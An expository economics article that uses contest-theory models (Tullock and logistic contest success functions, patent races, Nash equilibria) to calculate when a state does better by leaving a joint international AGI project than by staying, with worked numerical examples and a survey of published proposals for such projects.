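# Contest models of a state's decision to leave a joint AGI project

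## The decision to stay or leave, and what a model of it needs

A joint AGI project is a program in which several states develop artificial general intelligence together and divide the benefits by an agreed rule, which gives each member a claim to a share. A member can also choose exit, which means leaving to run its own program and try to build AGI first. Contest theory, a branch of economics, studies competitions in which every participant uses up resources whether it wins or loses. Economists can use it to calculate the value of exit, and therefore how large a member's claim must be for staying to be at least as good as leaving.

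Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, mean AI that could replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached, is stricter and requires the system to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The experts who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, mostly agree on human-level performance, broad scope and some autonomy. A model of exit can use any of these definitions, but it needs a recognizable point at which a state has achieved AGI, because it gives one prize to the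 state that gets there first and a smaller one to a state that does not. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an expert committee would, if necessary, decide when someone has reached that point.

### A race in round numbers

Suppose two equally strong states, A and B, share a project worth 100 units after costs. The numbers are invented, and a unit can be any measure that lets a government weigh money against security. A gets half, so staying brings it 50. If A leaves, the project ends and the two states race to AGI. The first to reach it gets 100, the winner's prize. The other gets 20, the loser's prize, because even a state that comes second will buy or copy some of the technology. A has an even chance of winning, so leaving brings it 60 on average.

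Before the cost of racing, leaving is worth 60 to A and staying is worth 50. Suppose each state in a race spends 20 on chips, electricity and researchers. Neither the winner nor the loser gets this money back, so leaving is worth only 40 to A, and it should stay. If A's share were 30 percent, it should leave. The break-even share, the smallest at which a member does at least as well by staying as by leaving, is 40 percent here.

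The effort figure of 20, unlike the others, follows from the contest success function, the formula that turns the contestants' efforts into each one's probability of winning. In the simplest such formula, a state's chance equals its share of the total effort. Winning is worth 80 more to A than losing, the difference between the two prizes. Suppose B puts in 20. If A puts in 10, it wins one time in three and ends up, on average, about 17 above the loser's prize. If A also puts in 20, it ends up 20 above. At 30 it wins three times in five but ends up only 18 above, because the extra effort outweighs the better chance of winning. So 20 is A's best response to 20, and the same is true for B.

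A pair of choices like this, where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, is a Nash equilibrium. A model of exit needs one because B will set its budget with A's in mind. An analyst who guessed B's spending instead could make leaving look as attractive or as foolish as they liked. The equilibrium also depends on the contest success function. These functions differ mainly in decisiveness, written r, which is how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning.

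### The exit inequality

In symbols, a member does better by leaving if

L + (W − L)g > sJ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for A |
|---|---|---|
| J | Value of the joint project | 100 |
| s | Share: the fraction of J that the member is promised, net of what it contributes | 0.5 |
| W | Winner's prize: what the state receives if it reaches AGI first | 100 |
| L | Loser's prize: what it receives if a rival does | 20 |
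| W − L | Prize spread: the amount really at stake in the contest | 80 |
| g | Contest value: the expected gain from the contest after paying for effort, as a fraction of the prize spread | 0.25 |

The right side is what the member gets by staying. The left side starts from L because even second place is worth L, and the race determines only who also gets the spread.

Let p be the leaver's chance of winning and e the cost of its effort. Racing brings pW + (1 − p)L − e, which equals L + (W − L)p − e. Dividing the last two terms by the spread, W − L, gives the contest value g = p − e/(W − L). For A that is 0.5 − 20/80, or 0.25. Since g already includes the cost of effort, subtracting it again would count it twice. Using p in place of g would leave that cost out and raise A's payoff from racing from 40 back to 60. This second mistake is probably the more tempting, since discussions of an AI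 race are usually about who is ahead.

Whatever formula a model uses for winning, g lies between 0 and 1 in equilibrium. It cannot fall below 0 because a state in a race can always decline to spend, and it cannot exceed 1 because that would be better than certain victory at no cost. A member therefore always leaves if its share is worth less than L and always stays if its share is worth W or more. For shares between those values, the decision depends on g.

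All of these quantities except J are specific to each member. A large economy with its own chip supply and a small one without will value winning and losing differently and have very different prospects in a race. The same terms may therefore justify leaving for one member and be clearly worth accepting for another.

The inequality also rests on assumptions that a government might reject. It compares averages, so it treats a sure 40 and a gamble worth 40 on average as equally good, whereas a cautious government would want a higher average before it gambled. It also assumes that the promise of s will be kept. A member that doubts the promise should use a lower s, which makes leaving look better. Much of the detail in Forethought's proposal addresses that doubt. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the project's data centers, and each founding member would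 hold a part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Both measures guard against the United States taking full control once AGI exists.

### Where the tools come from

The economist Gordon Tullock set out the lottery model of contests in 1980. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) traces it to the study of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a privilege, such as a monopoly license, rather than to produce anything. Firms competing for the license are in effect buying lottery tickets. A firm that spends more has a better chance of winning, but only one firm wins, and none of them recovers what it spent.

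The general version, the Tullock contest, raises each effort to the power r before comparing them. If A's effort is a and B's is b,

A's chance of winning = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

When r equals 1, this is the simple lottery from the example. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026), a study of contests between teams, treats the power form as the standard case.

*Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) calls Tullock's model arguably the most popular one for winner-take-all contests and notes that it is closely related to models of innovation contests and patent races. This makes it relevant to AGI development, which is primarily a research race. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) applies Tullock's formula to lobbying and derives it by modeling an arbiter who picks the side whose case looks better, with some randomness in the judgment. Contest models are also used to study armed conflict, and *Contest Dynamics Between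 Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) cites formal models of war and of wars over resources alongside Tullock's work.

No published model appears to treat exit from a joint AGI project in these terms, though the pieces exist separately. In *Compound Attrition Games* (2026), players choose a coalition, the coalitions compete, and only one collects the reward, so a player's payoff depends on both its share inside the coalition and the coalition's chance of winning. In *Pricing group membership* (2020), groups also form first and fight afterwards. Neither paper is about AGI. *Non-spatial Probabilistic Condorcet Election Methodology* (2015) comes closest in form to the exit inequality, since it measures an actor's incentive to start a contest by comparing the contest's expected value with the status quo. Research on AGI races mostly concerns whether rivals speed up or hold back. Abraham and colleagues,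 for example, give the first and second mover separate payoffs, but their two countries start as competitors and have no joint project to leave.

### Joint projects in late 2026

No group of states seems to be running a joint AGI project as of early December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on December 2. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a French presidential press release, it will be a non-profit laboratory built on open science. It starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have pledged over five years. The participating countries also plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory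 is expected to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI fits the exit inequality poorly because a laboratory that publishes its results gives outsiders much of what it gives members. A country that left would lose its say and its access to the pooled computers, but it could still read the papers. The inequality applies best to a project that does not share its models with outsiders.

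The United States and China, the two strongest AI powers, agreed in September to hold a dialogue about superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", as *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports. Neither step commits the two countries to building AGI together or gives either a share in a joint project.

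Proposals are more plentiful, and many borrow the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute, a think tank, found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the phrase "CERN for AI". Only some of these are for a joint effort to build frontier systems. Others are for a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs or an institute that tests models. They tend to be vague about how to divide the proceeds. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, recommends a benefit-sharing structure among the participating governments and businesses in its plan for Europe. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* lists the commercialization of the project's inventions among the design choices still open.

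*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further on exclusivity. It proposes a single facility with a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium on large training runs everywhere else. Members would share the benefits "equitably", but the proposal leaves the mechanism for later. The missing mechanism may not matter much for the first expected products, such as medical discoveries, because sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing. It matters a great deal for the profits of a system that automates large parts of the economy, where a model needs a value for s and "equitably" does not provide one.

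The proposal that does give numbers is modeled on Intelsat, an international body founded to own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, and that Intelsat is therefore a better precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project. The draft treaty of 2026 distributes profit in proportion to investment and fixes the equity split in advance. The United States gets 52 percent. The other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to all countries in good standing, roughly those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. The remaining 23 percent is for sale to later members, companies and individuals.

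Equity differs slightly from s, because s is net of contributions. Suppose the project yields 150 on an investment of 50, so that J is 100, and suppose the countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10 percent of the equity, so the holders of the other 90 percent cover the whole investment. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity, receives 78 and pays about 29, which leaves it with 49 and makes its s 0.49. (This arithmetic is not Forethought's.) The correction is small here, but it grows as the project gets more expensive relative to what it yields. The eight smaller founders hold far less equity, an average of just under 2 percent each.

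Forethought defends the American majority on the grounds that the United States dominates AI and would most likely do so without the joint project. This is an informal argument about the left side of the exit inequality, the value of going solo. It implies that a member that would do well alone has to get a large share. The same reasoning applies to building a rival AGI program, one of the threats other countries could use to get the United States to the table. The value of going solo can therefore affect the shares even if nobody ever leaves.

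The draft has no withdrawal clause, but under it a country that trains frontier models outside the project would lose its good standing and with it any AI-related trade. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny AI chips to states that stay out of MAGIC or break its rules. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* describes a plan by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield in which only countries that commit to safe computing practices may accumulate large amounts of computing power. In the inequality, a chip embargo lowers g, since the leaver pays more for the same effort, and a trade ban lowers L. On the whole, the published designs cover ways to make exit unattractive more fully than what a member gets for staying.

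The terms of the inequality depend on one another, so the order of modeling matters. The modeler starts with the contest success function, because g follows from it, and then solves the contest for g, once for races in which luck matters and again for races that the leader almost always wins. The two prizes come next. The modeler then decides whom the leaver would face, which may be a single rival or a bloc of remaining members still working together, and which shares would keep everyone in. The payoffs change again if the race is run with less care for safety. It is worth putting in numbers for AGI and checking the prediction against how people behave in contest experiments only after these steps.

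## Choosing how effort turns into a chance of winning

The contest success function determines how likely a state is to win the race to AGI if it puts in twice as much effort as its rival. In the Tullock contest, state A's chance of winning is a^r / (a^r + b^r), where a is its effort, b is its rival's effort and r is the decisiveness of the contest. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, and the odds on A are (a/b)^r to 1. With a two-to-one lead, A wins about 59% of the time when r is 0.5, 67% when r is 1, 80% when r is 2 and 94% when r is 4. When r is 0, effort makes no difference. As r grows without limit, the race becomes an all-pay contest, in which the state that puts in more effort always wins.

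The main alternative is the difference form, in which the gap between the efforts matters. Its usual version is a logistic curve:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(k(b − a)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The constant k plays the same role as r in the ratio form. The larger k is, the more a given lead in effort raises a side's chance of winning.

### Ratios or gaps

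The two forms differ most when one large program has a small lead over another. The table compares efforts of 10 against 5 with efforts of 100 against 95. The logistic row uses k = 0.139, which gives a program that leads by 5 a two-in-three chance of winning.

| Formula | Leader's chance, 10 against 5 | Leader's chance, 100 against 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, r = 0.5 | 59% | 51% |
| Ratio, r = 1 | 67% | 51% |
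| Ratio, r = 2 | 80% | 53% |
| Ratio, r = 4 | 94% | 55% |
| Logistic, k = 0.139 | 67% | 67% |

In the ratio form, a state leading 100 to 95 would win two times in three only if r were about 13.5. The forms also differ when both states double their effort. If A goes from 10 to 20 and its rival from 5 to 10, A's chance stays at 67% in the ratio form with r = 1 but rises from 67% to 80% in the logistic form.

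For research, the ratio form is usually more plausible. Five extra researchers can transform a team of five but would barely change a team of 95. The best argument for using the gap between efforts instead comes from war. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) thought the ratio form suited an idealized battle on open ground with full information, but that gaps fit better where the losing side has refuges and the winner gets tired or distracted.

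Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form is that neither one-sided surrender nor peace can be an equilibrium. A side that makes no effort is certain to lose to an opponent that makes any. If neither side makes an effort, either could go from an even chance to certain victory by making a tiny one. The logistic form allows both surrender and peace. With k at 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, Hirshleifer found an equilibrium in which neither side made any effort. When he raised the prize to 400 for one side only, that side's effort was about 66, while the other side made none and kept a 7% chance of winning.

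Much of this objection doesn't apply to a model of exit. Hirshleifer's formulas can describe either a chance of winning or a share of the spoils, and a side that surrenders keeps some of the spoils because the victor cannot find and seize everything. The exit inequality already accounts for what the loser keeps, through the payoff L. Adding a chance of winning at zero effort would mean that a state with no program of its own could still reach AGI first. The logistic form also allows a peaceful equilibrium, so a modeler who picks it with a low k may find, purely because of the formula, that leaving sets off no race and therefore has no downside. The logistic form is still a serious option, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use it in their model of an AI race.

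Neither formula, as written, allows for a state that is better than its rival at turning money into progress. *Contest Functions*, a survey of the field by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a version that multiplies each side's term by a weight. If effort means spending, a state that gets twice as much out of each dollar as its rival has a weight 2^r times as large. The cost ratio ρ (the stronger state's cost per unit of effective effort divided by the weaker state's) expresses the same advantage. A model should use only one of the two, since using both counts the advantage twice.

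### Axioms and luck

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived both forms from short lists of properties that a contest might have. The key property is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the contest between any two participants to depend only on their own efforts. If A is twice as likely to win as B, it stays twice as likely when C enters. A state's chance is again its share of the tickets in a lottery, and one further property determines how many tickets a given effort earns. The ratio form follows if multiplying every effort by the same number should leave the chances unchanged, and the logistic form follows if adding the same amount to every effort should leave them unchanged. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives the whole family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of these two requirements.

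The independence property is somewhat doubtful when three or more states are racing, though this isn't a problem with only two. Suppose B and C pursue the same technical approach and A pursues another. If the shared approach fails, B and C fail together, so C's entry mainly lowers B's chance of winning and hardly changes A's. According to Jia and colleagues, some empirical studies suggest that the property fails in many real contests.

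Economists have also derived the formulas by assuming that each contestant's performance combines effort with a random shock, and that the best performance wins. If the shocks add to effort and follow a bell curve, the result is the probit form, which is similar to the logistic. If they instead follow the extreme value distribution, which is slightly lopsided, the result is exactly the logistic form. If the shocks multiply effort, a suitable distribution gives the ratio form, and a low r means that luck is large compared with effort.

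The ratio form is the logistic form applied to the logarithm of effort, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The choice between them depends on whether a state's odds of winning rise by the same factor with each dollar added to its budget or with each doubling of the budget.

These derivations don't settle how much luck affects who wins. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) treats the exponent r as a measure of how well a contest's organizer can observe effort, which suits a competition among employees. An AGI race has no such organizer, so r has to come from how research leads to discovery.

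### Discovery races

*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) shows that two standard models of research competition are, under certain conditions, Tullock contests. In one of them, the innovation tournament, firms pay for experiments, each experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the best idea wins. If A runs 20 experiments and B runs 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to yield the best idea, so A wins two times in three, which matches the Tullock formula with r = 1.

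In a patent race, the first firm to make the discovery wins. Effort sets each firm's hazard rate, which is its chance of making the discovery in the next moment if nobody has made it yet. A firm with a rate of 10% a year is twice as likely to be first as a firm with a rate of 5%. But doubling a firm's budget usually less than doubles its rate, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. Jia and colleagues explain that with such diminishing returns, the patent race matches a Tullock contest with an r of at most 1. (The match also requires a discount rate close to zero and a limit on the size of the prize.) If doubling the budget raises the rate by only 41%, r is 0.5, and a firm that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59% of the time.

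The low r depends on discovery being memoryless, meaning that past work does not affect the current chance of success. A state that has worked on AGI for ten years would be no closer to it than one that has just started. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a contest is not really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

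When progress accumulates, a lead in effort counts for more even if nobody reacts to it. Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, studied competitions won by the first side to score a set number of points. If one point is enough to win, the chance of winning follows the ratio form with r = 1. If A scores twice as fast as B, it wins 67% of races to one point, 74% to two, 86% to five and 94% to ten, because luck evens out over more points. (These percentages are not Stern's own.) With this two-to-one lead, a race to ten points gives A about the same chance of winning as the ratio form with r = 4.

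If the rivals can see each other's progress, the one behind may also give up. In Fudenberg and colleagues' simplest model, a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier than the other, and the race is profitable for a single firm but not for two that both stay to the end. The follower then drops out at once, however small the head start. The leader would be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it would never quit. The follower would then have to quit, and if it foresees this, it has no reason to begin. Discovery is still random, and the follower might have had almost as good a chance as the leader, so the lead is decisive only because the follower quits. A Tullock contest has no stages or dates, so a modeler can only imitate this outcome, by using a high r or an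 all-pay contest.

Fudenberg and colleagues also found that the follower may stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader, for example by being first to a preliminary invention on which the final one depends. It may also stay in if each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, since it can then catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to nothing, the follower again gives up at once. For states, this means that secrecy keeps a trailing state in the race, and that good intelligence about a rival's program makes a small lead more decisive.

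The leader does not always win easily in a race where knowledge accumulates. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) models a race in which both current and past effort raise the chance of discovery. A firm that already knows a lot can ease off, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome. After Celera challenged the public Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, but Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft first, in 2000. However, the paper also finds that the follower may work less than the leader early on if there are increasing returns to knowledge. AI systems that speed up AI research could well produce such returns.

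An r of 1 or less therefore suits a race in which AGI depends on a single breakthrough that could come to anyone at any time. A high r is suitable only if research is cumulative and the race also has either many steps or a follower that can see it is behind and has little hope of jumping ahead.

### Races without a winner

All of the formulas above guarantee that somebody wins. A modeler who doubts this can add a constant c to the bottom of the fraction:

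A's chance of winning = a^r / (c + a^r + b^r)

If r is 1, c is 10 and each state puts in 20, each state has a 40% chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance that neither does. Jia and colleagues compare the constant c to a third contestant, Nature, whose effort never changes. In a patent race, the discount rate takes the place of c. If two states each have a 10% chance a year of reaching AGI and discount the future at 5% a year, each can expect 40% of the prize's value, and the other 20% is lost to waiting.

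A deadline has a similar effect. *Tournaments with a Standard* multiplies the ordinary Tullock chance of winning by the probability that somebody makes the discovery in time. If two states each have a 5% chance a year of building AGI and governments look only ten years ahead, each state has about a 32% chance of winning, and there is a 37% chance that neither has AGI by then. More effort by either state makes it less likely that neither succeeds.

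A race can also end in a draw because the contestants are too close, and then more effort by both sides does not make a draw less likely. Jia and colleagues model this with a formula that multiplies the rival's term by a constant greater than 1. With a constant of 1.5, two states that spend equally each win 40% of the time and draw the other 20%, however much they spend. This version would suit a race in which two states reach AGI within weeks of each other and neither gains much from being first.

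In either case the exit inequality needs a third payoff. The loser's prize L applies only if a rival has built AGI, so that there is something to buy or copy. The leaver probably gets less than L if nobody has built AGI and more if two states finish together.

### Leads that help the follower

*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) argues that several familiar conclusions of contest theory come from the kind of formula economists use and do not hold for contests in general. In a Tullock contest, whatever the value of r, extra effort by the leader makes the follower's effort less productive, which Sorokin and Matros call suppression. For example, suppose r = 1, the leader's effort is 20 and the follower's is 10. One more unit of effort by the follower adds about 2.2 percentage points to the follower's chance of winning. If the leader's effort rises to 30, the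 same unit adds only about 1.8.

The leader's spending can also make the follower's research more productive, when the leader's results leak out through imitation, reverse engineering or staff who change jobs. Sorokin and Matros call this empowerment, and they use a cubic formula that allows either empowerment or suppression. Uncertainty about a rival's costs lowers effort under suppression and raises it under empowerment. When costs are known, expected effort peaks at a moderate degree of suppression and falls beyond it.

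The cubic formula can't readily replace Tullock's because it produces probabilities below 0 or above 1 when efforts are very unequal. Sorokin and Matros have to cut it off at those limits, and efforts in a race between a small state and a superpower would often be too unequal for the formula to work. Even so, a Tullock contest will probably exaggerate how much a joint project's spending discourages a state that has left but can still learn from what the project publishes or leaks.

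### Why r is hard to estimate

Economists have written far more about where contest success functions come from than about measuring them in real contests, partly because they rarely observe effort. Jia and colleagues describe studies of war that use casualties or troop numbers as a proxy for effort, although morale and intelligence also help win battles and have no obvious measure. An AGI race has the same problem, because a government's budget shows little about the quality of its researchers or their ideas.

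Contestants also adjust their effort to their rivals' effort and to how the contest is going. Jia, in a study of professional basketball, left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also left out games played after March 31, when some teams already know where they will finish. A state that is far ahead in AI might ease off in the same way, and one that is far behind might stop trying. Spending would then depend partly on who was winning, and a simple comparison of spending with success would give the wrong value of r.

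More data might not show which formula is right. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023), a paper on the statistics of paired comparisons, notes that logistic and probit versions usually fit almost equally well. Stern found little difference between how well the two fit the results of a whole baseball season.

Effort has no natural unit. The ratio form gives the same chances whether effort is measured in dollars or euros, while k in the logistic form has to change with the currency. But even r depends on what the modeler counts as effort. Suppose research output grows with the square root of spending. A contest with r = 2 when effort means output has r = 1 when effort means spending, so a value of r is of little use without a definition of effort.

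To estimate how effort affects the chance of winning, statisticians need data in which each side sometimes wins, but the race to AGI may happen only once. A modeler therefore has to choose a range of values for this effect by reasoning about the technology, then check whether the state's decision to leave changes within that range.

### Common mistakes

The prize spread, W − L, and r enter the exit inequality separately. The spread multiplies the contest value g, whereas r affects g itself, so high stakes are not a reason to raise r. When people call AGI a winner-take-all race, they are usually describing the spread. A memoryless patent race that leaves the loser with nothing is also winner-take-all, but its r is at most 1. A sprint between two friends for a five-dollar bet has a high r, because the faster runner nearly always wins, even though the spread is small.

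Another mistake is to treat a state's share of total spending as its chance of winning. This is correct for equally efficient states when r is 1. At r = 2, a state that accounts for a third of the spending against a single rival has only a one-in-five chance of winning.

Inconsistent notation also causes trouble. The parameter called r here is μ for Jia and colleagues, m for Hirshleifer and τ for Deng and colleagues. Stern uses r for the number of points to score, and Doraszelski uses it for the interest rate. A reader who copied "r = 0.05" from a patent-race model into the Tullock formula would end up modelling something very close to a coin toss.

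## Solving for the solo payoff when luck matters

After choosing a Tullock contest and a value of r, a modeler can find the contest value g by working out how much each state would spend. In the example of states A and B, comparing three budgets was enough to show that 20 was A's best response to 20. Calculus gives the budgets for other values of r, for more than two states and for states of unequal strength. This method works as long as luck matters enough for each state to settle on a single budget, an outcome economists call a pure-strategy equilibrium.

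### From payoff to spending

Let a and b be the two states' efforts and c the cost to A of one unit of effort. A's expected payoff from racing is

L + (W − L) × a^r / (a^r + b^r) − c × a

A picks the a that makes this as large as possible, given b. At that point a little more effort brings in exactly what it costs. This is the first-order condition, which comes from setting the derivative to zero:

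(W − L) × r × a^(r−1) × b^r / (a^r + b^r)² = c

The condition becomes much simpler after multiplying both sides by a, since a^r / (a^r + b^r) is A's chance of winning, p, and b^r / (a^r + b^r) is its chance of losing, 1 − p:

A's spending = r × p(1 − p) × (W − L)

We can also derive this rule by supposing that A spends 1% more. Its odds improve by about r percent, which raises p by about r × p(1 − p) percentage points. At the best budget, the value of that gain equals the extra spending. With r = 1 and an even chance of winning, A spends a quarter of the prize spread of 80, or 20, as found earlier.

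Subtracting the spending from the chance of winning, both as fractions of the spread, gives

g = p − r × p(1 − p)

For a given r, the cost term is largest when p is one half, meaning the race is close. g does not depend on the size of the spread. *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016) attributes this to the chances depending only on the ratio of efforts. If AGI became twice as valuable to both states, both would spend twice as much, and the odds and g would not change.

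### Equal states

When n equally strong states race, each has a chance of 1/n, so

g = 1/n − r(n − 1)/n²

Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives an equivalent formula, which is valid when r is at most n/(n − 1).

| Number of states | g at r = 0.5 | g at r = 1 | Share of the spread that all states together spend at r = 1 | Highest valid r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 50% | 2 |
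| 3 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.063 | 75% | 1.33 |

Each state spends a little less when there are more rivals, but the race as a whole uses up more of the spread.

For two states the formula reduces to g = (2 − r)/4. Each wins half the time whatever r is, so a more decisive contest only increases their effort. At r = 0 neither state makes any effort, and each can expect half the spread. At r = 1.5 each is left with 0.125, a value that Deng and colleagues also use in an example. At r = 2 each state's effort equals half the spread, which is also its expected winnings, so nothing is left.

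In the example, where W is 100 and L is 20, leaving is therefore worth 60 − 20r to A, which is 50 at r = 0.5 and 40 at r = 1. Staying is worth 50, so A should leave if r is below 0.5 and stay if it is above. Between equals, leaving is most attractive when the race is mostly luck, because neither side has much reason to spend on it.

### When the rival reacts

Calculating A's solo payoff from B's present budget instead of the equilibrium can overstate it, because B may spend more once the joint project ends. Suppose B spends only 5 on its own program while the joint project lasts. With r = 1 and a spread of 80, A's best response to an effort of b is √(80b) − b, which is 15 when b = 5. A would then win with probability 3/4, and its expected payoff after subtracting its effort would be 45 above the loser's prize. Leaving would appear to be worth 65, and A would appear to need a 65 percent share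 to stay.

But B's best response to 15 is almost 20. Once B raises its budget, A's payoff is only about 20 above the loser's prize, L, so leaving is worth about 40. An analyst who expected B to spend 80 would instead undervalue leaving, because A's best response to 80 is to spend nothing, which yields only L.

A cannot assume that spending more will make B spend less, either. Corchón points out that a player's best response in this contest can rise or fall as the rival's effort increases. Here it rises until the rival's effort reaches 20, then falls.

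### Unequal states

A's chance of losing is B's chance of winning, so p(1 − p) is the same for both. If the spread is also the same, the spending rule gives both states the same budget, however unequal they are. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) derives this by combining the two first-order conditions. The stronger state gets more effort for its money, so if its cost ratio ρ is 0.5, it puts in twice the weaker state's effort.

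To keep the formulas short, let k = ρ^r. The odds on the stronger state are then 1 to k, and

Stronger state's chance of winning = 1/(1 + k)

Spending by each state, as a fraction of the spread = rk/(1 + k)²

g for the stronger state = (1 + k − rk)/(1 + k)²

g for the weaker state = k(1 + k − r)/(1 + k)²

If r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25, then k is the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, and the stronger state wins two times in three. Each state spends 0.25/2.25, or 0.111, of the spread. That leaves the stronger state with 0.667 − 0.111 = 0.556 and the weaker one with 0.333 − 0.111 = 0.222.

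| r | ρ | Stronger state's chance | Spending by each state | g, stronger | g, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59% | 0.121 | 0.464 | 0.293 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.556 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.040 |

The rows for r = 1 agree with the equilibrium that Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) use for a bargaining experiment in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*. There, a player's expected payoff is the prize multiplied by (rival's cost / sum of both costs)². With costs of 2 and 7, the stronger player expects (7/9)², or 60% of the prize, and the weaker one (2/9)², or 5%. Setting ρ to 2/7 in the formulas above gives the same numbers.

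A chip embargo could also make leaving less valuable. Suppose A and B start as equals and an embargo doubles A's cost of effort. At r = 1, A's contest value falls from 0.25 to 0.111, and the value of leaving falls from 40 to 29. At r = 0.5, the value of leaving falls less, from 50 to 43.

The two states may also differ in how much they stand to gain. Corchón shows that the outcome depends on each side's cost divided by the value it places on the prize. If A and B are equally efficient but B's spread is twice as large, their chances of winning are the same as if the spreads were equal and A were half as efficient. Each state spends the same fraction of its own spread, so B spends twice as much money.

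How the rival reacts to such a difference depends on which side is the favorite. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found that both sides work harder if the underdog comes to value the prize more. If the favorite comes to value it more, the favorite works harder and the underdog reduces its effort.

### Odds are not payoffs

At r = 1, g is the square of the chance of winning. A modeler who uses the chance of winning as g overstates the payoff for every state, and the error is proportionally largest for the weakest state. When ρ is 0.25, the weaker state has a 20% chance of winning, but its contest value g is only 0.04.

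This can reverse the conclusion about a joint project. Suppose the project is again worth 100, each member would get 100 for winning and 20 for losing, and one member is four times as efficient as the other. With r = 1, leaving is worth about 71 to the stronger member and 23 to the weaker. These add up to 94, so some division of the 100 keeps both in. If the modeler instead weights the prizes by each member's chance of winning, the figures are 84 and 36. These add up to 120, so no division of the 100 seems to keep both in.

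If two sides divide a prize in proportion to their chances of winning it, each is better off than if they had fought, by the amount it would have spent on fighting. That amount is the same for both sides. Herbst and colleagues base one of their peaceful proposals on this division and show that a standard theory of bargaining, due to John Nash, gives the same result.

### Two effects of decisiveness

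A higher r gives the stronger state better odds for the same cost advantage, but it also makes both sides spend more. When one state is twice as efficient as the other, moving from r = 0.5 to r = 1 raises its chance of winning from 59% to 67%. Each side's spending rises more, from 12% to 22% of the spread, so the stronger state's contest value falls slightly. When it is four times as efficient, the same change raises its chance of winning from 67% to 80% and spending by only five points, so its contest value rises. The weaker state is worse off in both cases because its odds fall and it spends more.

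A state therefore needs a large advantage to benefit from a more decisive race. When the outcome is pure luck (r = 0), a small rise in r helps the stronger state only if it is more than about 2.7 times as efficient as its rival. For a state that is twice as efficient, g starts at 0.5 when r = 0, which is equivalent to tossing a coin and spending nothing. It falls to about 0.443 near r = 1.16 and then recovers only slightly, staying below 0.5, before the formulas stop applying.

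Corchón makes a similar comparison for r = 1, between the contest and an even chance without one. In terms of efficiency, the stronger side prefers the contest only if its advantage is greater than 1 + √2, or about 2.4. The threshold is not very sensitive to r, and at r = 0.5 it is about 2.6. (Corchón works out only the case of r = 1.)

Sahm (2022) shows in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* that total effort (here, spending) in a contest between unequal players first rises and then falls as r increases and the contest becomes more decisive. Spending falls because the race eventually becomes so lopsided that neither side gains much from a bigger budget. Within the range of the formulas, the turning point comes when the stronger state's chance of winning reaches about 82%. For a state ten times as efficient as its rival, this happens at an r of only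 0.67. As r rises further, the stronger state's odds improve and it spends less. If its advantage is less than about 3.6 to one, spending rises with r for as long as the formulas hold.

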